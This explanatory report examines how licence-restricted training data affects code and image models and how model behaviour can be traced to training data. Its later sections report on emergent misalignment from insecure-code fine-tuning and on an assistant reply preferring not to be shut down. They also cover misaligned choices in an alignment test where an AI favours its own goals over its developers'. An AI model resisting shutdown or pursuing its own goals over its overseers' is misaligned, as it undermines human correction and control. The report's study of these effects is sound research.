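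So far there has been little revenue to share. KB, the Dutch national library, describes the February 2026 version as a beta. TNO began with five pilot customers and planned a wider release for the second half of the year, but this does not appear to have happened by early December.

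## Is the loss the same for code and images?

A licence rule ought to reduce capability least in code, because programmers have attached licences to their work for decades. Kandpal and colleagues call code one of the most openly licensed forms of text, and Comma did best on programming tests. But most public code has no licence. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) examined 137 million public GitHub repositories (project folders), and their software found no licence in more than 80% of them. They collected 29.6 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. About a tenth of it, 3.1 terabytes, had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache, which requires little beyond credit. The share was about half for Rust and a quarter for Python, but only 3% for TypeScript.

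Kocetkov and colleagues left out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require modified versions to carry the same terms, because supporters of those licences had objected to AI training. The Open Definition allows such conditions, so a permissive-only rule is stricter than an open-licence rule. Even so, the permissive code, a tenth of GitHub, takes up more space than the whole filtered Common Pile.

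### The Stack experiment

Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on Python, each for 236 billion tokens. Some were trained only on permissively licensed files, and others on files under any licence or none. The team also varied whether it first removed near-duplicates, which are files almost identical to another file. Because programmers often copy each other's work, near-duplicates made up 54% of the permissive collection by volume. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two Python tests, with one attempt per task and with 100.

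| Training files | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, near-duplicates kept | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 |
| Permissive, near-duplicates removed | 13.9 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 54.7 |
| Any licence or none, near-duplicates kept | 13.1 | 36.7 | 17.4 | 53.6 |
| Any licence or none, near-duplicates removed | 16.6 | 44.0 | 23.0 | 61.0 |

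With 100 attempts per problem, removing near-duplicates raised the permissive model's scores by about ten points and brought it level with the model trained on all the code, including duplicates. But the same cleaning also helped the unrestricted model, which still led by seven points on HumanEval and six on MBPP. Leaked test questions don't explain the lead, because deleting the files containing HumanEval problems and retraining widened the gap on that test to 9.5 points.

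So there is a clear loss even in the favourable case. As Kocetkov and colleagues stress, the permissive model did match Codex and CodeGen, earlier code models of similar size that scored 36.3 and 35.2 on HumanEval. The Comma models likewise matched older rivals.

Repetition probably explains part of the gap. The cleaned permissive Python came to 80 gigabytes, so the model must have gone through it roughly ten times, compared with perhaps three times for the unrestricted code. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the extra repetition is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the training tokens, which seems too little to explain a seven-point gap. The rest may arise because much unlicensed code is presumably coursework and small personal scripts, which resemble the short exercises in these tests more than mature software libraries do. Consistent with this, Kocetkov and colleagues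 found that permissively licensed files tend to be longer. If so, code has a milder version of the problem with blogs.

The experiment covered one programming language and very small models, and nobody appears to have repeated it at a useful size.

### From StarCoder to Mellum 2

BigCode, the research collaboration behind The Stack, trained the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder on that dataset. StarCoder was the best open-access code model when it came out in May 2023, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). For the successor, BigCode dropped the permissive-only rule. It still excluded code under copyleft and commercial licences but added files with no licence, whose owners have granted no permission to use them. For 32 popular languages, the deduplicated collection grew from 0.9 to 6.5 terabytes. StarCoder2-15B matched or beat Meta's CodeLlama-34B, which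 is more than twice its size, but because its training data included unlicensed files, the result doesn't show how well a model trained only on permissive code would perform.

Few other developers document any licence rule. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) studied 18 models and found that only StarCoder 2 had its own documented licence filter. Some teams still use the older permissively licensed data. *EngGPT2* (2026) took its code from StarCoder's training set, which holds about 250 billion tokens and honours removal requests up to February 2023.

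*Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes Mellum 2, a model that the software company JetBrains trained partly on raw source files, all of which have permissive licences. The model has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. It was trained on these files three times, and they supplied roughly 958 billion of its 10.6 trillion training tokens. The table compares it with other small models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and EvalPlus, which averages extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Some versions write out their reasoning before answering.

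| Model | LiveCodeBench, with reasoning | LiveCodeBench, without | EvalPlus, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum 2 | 69.9 | 37.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 59.8 | 28.2 | 67.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 42.7 | 42.4 | 74.1 |

Limiting source files to permissive licences evidently doesn't prevent a small model from competing in 2026. But Mellum 2 was also trained on Common Crawl, including web pages that contain code, and on a large amount of synthetic code. Either could bring back what the licence rule removed.

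No model trained only on permissively licensed code and other open text appears to come close to the best models of 2026. Researchers have few such models to choose from. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) selected models whose makers had paid attention to licences, including Comma and StarCoder2 Instruct, but the training data for StarCoder2 Instruct's base model included unlicensed files. Comma-2T scored less than half as high on HumanEval as Qwen3 8B, itself a small model from 2025. Qwen3 had a far larger training budget, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to licences.

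### The duty to give credit

Permissively licensed code still comes with conditions. The MIT, BSD and Apache licences let anyone reuse a program if copies keep the author's notice, but a code model normally produces its output without one. Kocetkov and colleagues say that users of The Stack should respect the licence of each file. Only about half a percent of the repositories they examined carry the Unlicense or CC0, which don't require credit, so a developer who wanted to avoid having to give credit would have almost no code left to train on.

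Courts have not settled whether a model breaks these licences. A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their code without attribution. The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected their claim under a US law against removing copyright information in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). It reasoned that Copilot removes nothing because it creates new works that never contained the information. The court declined to consider a separate argument about the training data because the programmers had forfeited it. Their claim that the defendants breached the licences had survived in the lower court and wasn't part of the appeal, as National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* explains.

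Software can supply some of the missing credit. The tool in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) searches the training corpus for code similar to the model's output and shows the closest matches with their authors. It works only if the developer makes the corpus available. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches the web instead, so it also works for closed models, and looks up the licence of each likely source. Both tools detect similarity, which doesn't prove copying, because two programmers often write the same short function independently.

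The licence records can also be wrong. For The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues accepted a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a restricted file could get in if one programmer carelessly copied it into such a repository. Nguyen and colleagues included The Stack in MixtureVitae knowing that its filter works by repository and can't guarantee that every file is permissively licensed.

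### CommonCanvas

Text-to-image models learn from pictures paired with captions. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 on LAION-2B, a list of about two billion web images and their accompanying text. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on 67 million Creative Commons pictures from Flickr. Only 26 million of these allow commercial use, so most of the collection does not meet the Open Definition.

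Fewer than a third of the pictures came with any text, and that was often just a title or a web address. Gokaslan and colleagues therefore used BLIP-2, a model trained on web images, to generate the captions. They call this "telephoning", after the children's game, because details get lost. For a picture of Snoopy, BLIP-2 produced "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a model trained on that caption doesn't learn the name. They also used OpenCLIP, another web-trained model, to turn the user's words into numbers that the image model can use. Much of the model's ability to interpret language therefore came from the web, even though the pictures were licensed.

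The team trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random subsets of LAION to find out whether 67 million images were enough. They scored each version with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Versions trained on 10 million and 90 million images did about as well as one trained on 1.1 billion, and quality fell only at 1 million. Automatic scores don't always reflect what people notice, so the team also showed people pairs of images made from the same prompt and asked which they preferred.

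People chose the small model trained on the 26 million commercial pictures over Stable Diffusion 2 in 37% of comparisons, and the small model trained on all 67 million in 38%. Both are clear losses, though Gokaslan and colleagues describe their models as "slightly less preferred". The extra 41 million pictures made almost no difference, which supports the finding that quantity wasn't the problem.

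A larger version of CommonCanvas did as well as Stable Diffusion 2, with no statistically significant difference. But its image network had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 865 million in Stable Diffusion 2. This shows that a bigger network can make up the deficit from restricted training data. A web-trained model of the larger size might well have done better still, so the result doesn't rule out a deficit.

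### What it drew badly

CommonCanvas did worst on faces, general photography and paintings. An experiment suggests that the captions were the cause, rather than a shortage of these subjects among Flickr's open pictures. Gokaslan and colleagues took 90 million web images from LAION, replaced their captions with ones generated by BLIP-2, and trained Stable Diffusion 2 on the result. Its scores dropped on the same three kinds of picture, but not on MS COCO, a test with human-written captions.

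The test prompts for faces, photography and paintings came from web captions, which are worded differently from BLIP-2's captions. The scoring software was also trained on web captions and may give higher scores to models trained on them. So part of the measured weakness comes from a mismatch in style, similar to the one Luo and colleagues found when they rewrote HellaSwag in old prose.

CommonCanvas was also worse than Stable Diffusion 2 at drawing named celebrities. Captions that leave out names would have this effect, and the training pictures were about a decade old. Gokaslan and colleagues note that this weakness may be good for privacy. Jordan Meyer, who was building a rival model on public-domain images, said in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* that CommonCanvas's photographs can look "washy" and its paintings tend to lack detail.

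The model could still draw some things that its licences don't cover. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by the large commercial version. The paper describes the training set as free of copyrighted images of such characters, yet it also reproduces what it labels as examples of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from the dataset. These may be photographs of costumes or toys, in which case the photographer could license the photograph but not the character.

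### Licensed image models since 2025

Several companies sell image models trained on pictures they have paid for, and Bria has published the most about its own. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, reports 479 million licensed images for its model FIBO, about 18 times as many as the commercial part of the CommonCanvas collection. Bria's *Fibo* advertises "100% licensed training data", but the legal summary qualifies that claim. Other companies' AI models wrote the image captions, and Bria didn't train two of FIBO's parts. A language model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web and other text interprets the prompt, and a component from Alibaba compresses and restores images. Bria says it "makes no representation" about where the training data for these two parts came from.

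The evidence on quality is thinner. In PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025), Bria's chief executive claimed "equivalent performance" to models trained on scraped pictures. Bria's white paper on its earlier model, Bria 3.2, placed it in the top tier with two web-trained models, Flux.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Outside platforms collected the ratings, and the human judges didn't know which model had made which picture, but Bria designed and published the study. The study also ranked Adobe's Firefly 4, another model trained on licensed pictures, last for overall quality. Bria attributed this partly to Firefly's limited programming interface and lack of options for further training, which have little to do with how its pictures look.

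Bria reports 247 blind comparisons by human raters for FIBO 1.5, released in August 2026, all against the previous FIBO. These can show progress but not how the model compares with web-trained rivals. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Moonvalley's Marey as a video model trained on licensed footage but gives no test results. No licensed image or video model appears to have a published counterpart that differs only in being trained on web data, so the size of the loss at current quality is unknown.

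### What makes a domain easy or hard

The loss depends less on how much of a field's work is openly licensed than on whether people openly license the same kinds of work that they keep closed. Only a tenth of the code on GitHub is permissively licensed, and the CommonCanvas collection is about 3% of the size of LAION-2B, yet both were large enough to train respectable models. Flickr's users put Creative Commons licences on millions of their own pictures, presumably including many of pets, meals and holidays. This may be why open image models have no obvious weakness in everyday scenes, whereas open text models do.

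Doing without unlicensed data is harder when users want current culture, because celebrities and the owners of film characters seldom permit the use of their likenesses or characters. Bria deliberately excludes public figures and copyrighted characters, which matters to someone who wants a parody of a politician but not to an advertiser who needs a picture of a kitchen. Code also goes out of date as libraries change, and a model trained on The Stack can't have learned functions written after data collection ended in June 2022. But programmers keep publishing new versions under open licences, so a fresh download fixes most of this.

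Code also comes with written explanations. In a sample of 10,000 Python files, Kocetkov and colleagues found that comments and built-in documentation made up 18% of the text, so a model can learn what a function does from its author's description. Images rarely come with anything comparable, and both CommonCanvas and Bria used captions generated by other models. A stricter test would be to train the captioning model and the text encoder on permitted material as well, then compare the result with a model of the same size trained on web data.

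## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

Some of a model's behaviour can be traced to its training data. With a copy of the corpus, software can find within seconds where a model's exact words occur in it. Researchers have also traced bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, to particular examples, and reduced it by removing them. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is harder to trace, because it comes from many documents that each contribute very little. These tracing methods are called training data attribution. They work the same way whoever owns the text, so open licensing mainly changes who may examine it.

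### What an investigator needs

Tracing a behaviour to training data requires the training text, a record of each document's source, the order of the documents in training, and the right to share all this with people who want to check the result. An open licence provides only the right to share. Talkie's training text is almost entirely out of copyright, but its makers released the models without the text, so outsiders can't search it. Common Corpus is public, but its licence records are incomplete.

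By contrast, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, beginning with the three-trillion-token corpus described in *Dolma* (2024). Much of that text comes from web pages that the institute doesn't own. Researchers can freely use it to trace the models' behaviour as long as the owners don't object.

Copyright owners objected to the Pile, which included the pirated books in Books3. In July 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken down, and by 2024 the whole Pile was gone from its original site, although copies still circulated. Anyone who repeats an old experiment on the Pile now has to find one of those copies and accept the legal risk of passing it on. The Common Pile should be much safer from takedown demands, except for any wrongly licensed documents that slipped through.

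The order in which a model saw its training data is a separate record from the data itself. The best-known example is for EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points during training and published the order of the training text. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used these records to estimate how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. Literature had more influence early in training, and science and technology had more later. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share of examples that pushed it away from its final state rose from about 1% or less to between 8% and 10%. This shows that a document's effect can depend on when it appears in training, although distance between parameters doesn't measure any particular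 behaviour.

A document's influence also depends on how often it is used in training. Comma's developers repeated some sources and used only part of others, so the dataset files alone don't show how much weight each document had.

### Searching for the exact words

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for three OLMo models while the user waits. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning text.

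The system relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every word position in the corpus, sorted like dictionary entries by the text that starts there. To find a match, the software takes the model's reply from some word onwards and looks up where that text would fall in the list. The whole text is almost never there, but the longest match is with the entry just before or just after that place, so the software compares the reply with those two. Searching a list this long takes only about 40 comparisons, and the software searches from every starting point in the reply at once.

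The full process has five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the reply that appear word for word in the corpus, without running on past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The software multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest results, about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each passage.
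4. Merge passages that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard text search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

The first three steps take 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with no graphics processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. The filtered Common Pile has about a tenth as many distinct tokens, so an index of it would need around 4 terabytes.

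Liu and colleagues give examples of what users can learn. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found the same words in web pages, and readers could use the pages' addresses to judge their reliability. A line in OLMo's Tolkien-style story, "I'm going on an adventure", also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. A calculation in OLMo's correct answer to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in its fine-tuning data, which suggests the model may have recalled that step instead of working it out.

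These matches don't prove that a document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them that way, or even as evidence that the output is true. The model might have written the same sentence without the matching page, because other pages state the fact in different words or because the phrase is an obvious one. The search also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token extracts of code, but fell far behind a rival method on extracts longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each changed name breaks the match into short pieces that many files share.

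### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Influence functions address the question of cause directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developer had left out one document and trained again. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled this old statistical technique up to language models with 52 billion parameters. For a corpus of N documents, the estimated change in an output *f* from removing document *z* is

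change in *f* ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

- θ is the list of the model's parameters after training.
- *f* is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on document *z*. It gives the direction in parameter space that would make the model predict the document worse, which is roughly where the parameters drift when the document is gone.
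- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the drift in those directions.
- ∇f(θ) gives the effect on the output of a small move in each parameter. The superscript ᵀ means that the formula multiplies it with the drift, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

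For example, a model might have a single parameter, *p*, the probability that it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and not "Sydney". The corpus has ten documents, eight with Canberra and two with Sydney, so training gives p = 0.8. The output of interest is *p* itself, so ∇f = 1.

The loss on a Sydney document is −log(1 − p), whose gradient at *p* = 0.8 is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The curvature of the average loss is 0.8/0.8² + 0.2/0.2² = 6.25. Removing one Sydney document should therefore raise *p* by (1/10) × 5/6.25 = 0.08, to 0.88. Retraining on the other nine documents gives 8/9, or 0.889, close to the estimate. For a Canberra document the gradient is −1/0.8 = −1.25, so removing one should lower *p* by 0.02. Each Sydney document has four times as much influence as each Canberra document, because the Canberra documents repeat one another.

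In a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to write down. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and represents its share of H with much smaller matrices. The software must still compute gradients for every document it considers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that ranking a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents and processed 80 questions together.

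In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a tracing method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of the C4 corpus. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it, so later queries don't need another pass over the text. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes, about 60 times as much disk space per token as OLMoTrace uses. At that rate, the filtered Common Pile would need roughly 250 terabytes, which is expensive but feasible for a well-funded laboratory.

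The formula also assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters. Developers of language models stop training before that point, and many sets may be equally good. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as predictions of how the finished model would respond to further training that kept it close to its present state. They tested the estimates against that narrower standard, without retraining the model from scratch.

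### Checking the estimates by retraining

The real test of whether a document affected a model's behaviour is to retrain the model without it, but this requires a full pretraining run for each document. The result may still be unclear, because chance differences between two training runs can be larger than the effect of one document. Researchers therefore remove groups of documents or use smaller training runs.

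Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the most direct test so far on pretraining, using mostly open text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or connected the two names in a fact. For questions that only the original model got right, presumably because it had learned from the removed sentences, they checked how many of those sentences were among the ten that each tracing method ranked as most influential. The table compares the best influence method with BM25.

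| Removed sentences | Found by the best influence method | Text search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" and similar | up to 51% | about the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" and similar | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" and similar | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from Common Corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

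Text search finds "himself" perfectly because it only has to match the word. Its low scores on facts are partly due to the test, which ranked sentences by the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25, a text-search method, did much better when they ranked sentences by the right answer alone.

The influence methods were often less wrong than the percentages suggest. Many of the other sentences they picked contained part of the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

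Facts were hard to trace even by retraining. On the facts that Common Corpus covered, removing the sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%, so the model still got most of its correct answers without them. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also guess. If a corpus mentions Paris constantly, "Paris" is a good guess for many questions about France. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked most influential mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

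Common Corpus was also a poor source of facts. Only 601 of the 7,731 facts in the test had both names appear together at least ten times in the 5.6 billion tokens, compared with 3,221 in a slightly smaller amount of Wikipedia text. The researchers therefore had to train a second model on Wikipedia, which is also openly licensed.

Chang and colleagues found the same difference between passages that state a fact and passages that teach it to the model, at a much larger scale. For each of 5,415 facts, they had each method pick ten passages from C4 and checked whether any of them stated the fact. Then, instead of retraining the model, which would take more compute, they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

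| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Plain text search is clearly better than TrackStar at finding where a fact is written. TrackStar is better at finding passages that push the model towards the answer, but the one-step test favours it, because TrackStar selects passages by estimating almost the same quantity the test measures. Some of its choices make sense on reflection. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, it found a passage about his birth in Amsterdam. For a question about the city where a man named Alemayehu had died, it found a page about another Alemayehu, which suggests that the model had guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other choices look like noise, such as a podcast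 about games and comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

Word order may also explain why a passage can state a fact and have little influence. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero unless the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. BM25 ignores word order and would return the passage either way.

Chang and colleagues also used TrackStar to check errors, tracing 1,592 answers that the benchmark marked wrong. They found support in the corpus for 28.5% of them, and many of these were correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the benchmark's answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

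The most useful work on why influence methods fail is *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When one document taught each fact, an influence method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a keyword-search method, performed well in both cases because each invented fact contained distinctive words.

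Part of the problem is that the gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. A fact the model knows well therefore leaves almost no gradient at the words that matter, and the rest of the document dominates the signal. Yu and colleagues removed the shrinking factor and scored each document only by its strongest few words. In one test, these two changes raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also improved results on an older benchmark of real facts, where the researchers checked it by retraining. Nobody appears to have tried the changes on a full pretraining corpus.

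*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. This would be a serious problem if payments to authors depended on these estimates.

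No attribution study of Comma or the Common Pile appears to have been published by December 2026. The Common Pile is small enough to index and its licences allow anyone to share the results, so it would suit this research better than the Pile does.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour

Attribution has worked best on fine-tuning data, where researchers have thousands of examples to search instead of billions, and retraining takes little enough compute that they can check the answer. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

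In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics. Another model rated the fine-tuned models for "evil" from 0 to 100. The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again, which substantially lowered the rating in every case. Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of examples could produce a higher rating than training on all of them. With the insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10.

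Ordinary influence functions did worst where the answer they were tracing contained irrelevant details. When asked about revenge, one model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The influence function picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the answer in the formula with a direction they had already found in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "evil". The new ranking picked out examples about crime and conspiracy theories, and filtering by it worked better on all four datasets.

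A much faster method measures how strongly each example activates the same direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for the influence function. It worked well on medical advice and opinions but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, probably because a wrong sum contains nothing overtly evil. A keyword search would presumably fail there for the same reason.

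Kowal and colleagues also tried real data, a collection of volunteers' conversations of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the low-compute method rated safest gave the same score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. These ratings are all very low on a scale of 100, so the safety gain is small, but the test detected no loss of ability.

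Some unwanted habits come from the rewards used in training rather than from any document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings. To find the cause, OpenAI needed a record of its rewards, because even a perfect record of the pretraining text would not have revealed it.

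### Behaviour spread over thousands of documents

Grosse and colleagues traced a more worrying answer, in which an AI assistant, asked whether it consented to being shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about Israeli coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

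This supports the view that the assistant was imitating characters in its training text and had not formed a plan to survive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but the researchers traced it through smaller models that had only been pretrained. They searched a fraction of the corpus and did not retrain without the passages. Outsiders can't repeat the search because Anthropic, where most of the team worked, has not published the corpus.

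Removing Clarke's novel would probably have changed very little. An influence of 1 on their scale means adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Across the eight replies they plotted, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, a rise of about 11%. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. But they scanned millions of passages, so 1% is tens of thousands.

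Skills are also spread across many documents. Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones, using models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type, and many of these documents showed the method in formulas or code. An investigator can therefore identify the kind of text from which the model learned to calculate a slope, but not the specific document.

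Adding up the estimates for single documents doesn't solve this. In the Canberra example, removing any one of the eight Canberra documents lowers *p* by an estimated 0.02, so removing all eight should lower it by 0.16, to 0.64. But *p* would fall to zero, because only the Sydney documents would be left. As with the gardening books, each document looks unimportant while the others remain. A developer has to remove the whole group and train again to find out what effect it has.

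## Does a documented corpus help find and remove harmful data?

Attribution traces a model's behavior back to its training text. In an audit, someone examines the corpus before training and removes or adds documents to try to change what the model will know or do. Two large experiments suggest that this can work, but in both, software identified the relevant documents from their text alone, without any record of their source or owner. Source records seem to matter most for text written by another model, because such text can influence a model in ways that no reader would notice.

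### Removing hazardous biology

The most thorough test concerns knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from the filtered web crawl DCLM. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without documents about hazardous biology.

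To find those documents, the team had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 specialist texts. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents. The looser one passed those in the final set to a small classifier, which assessed each document's full text and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

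On the standard test of hazardous knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The team found no loss on questions about everyday scenes or practical problems, or on exam questions outside biology. This fits the opt-out experiments, in which removing a similar share of a web corpus did not clearly harm general ability.

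A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo an open-weight model's safety training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, and the models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards lasted. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they were missing.

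O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. The retraining text is about 0.06% the size of the pretraining text, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power, since the collection they used, with its tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that a user supplies. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence the team tried withstood retraining and supplied text together.

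### Stories about misbehaving AI

Pretraining data also includes novels, news reports and safety research that describe how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's own choices. They used the same model size and web corpus as O'Brien and colleagues, and built their baseline on that team's unfiltered model.

The training data for a second model was filtered with keyword lists to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of non-human minds, such as the computer Hal. This cut about 9% of the documents. Two more models were trained on the whole corpus plus synthetic text, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

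The test has 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between its developers' goals and its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before chat training.

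| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Whole corpus plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Whole corpus plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and the benefit carried over to situations that the added documents didn't cover.

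The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may both come from a model too weak to answer the questions reliably. The extra bad stories made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower rates are better evidence that text about AI matters, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as hostile discussion.

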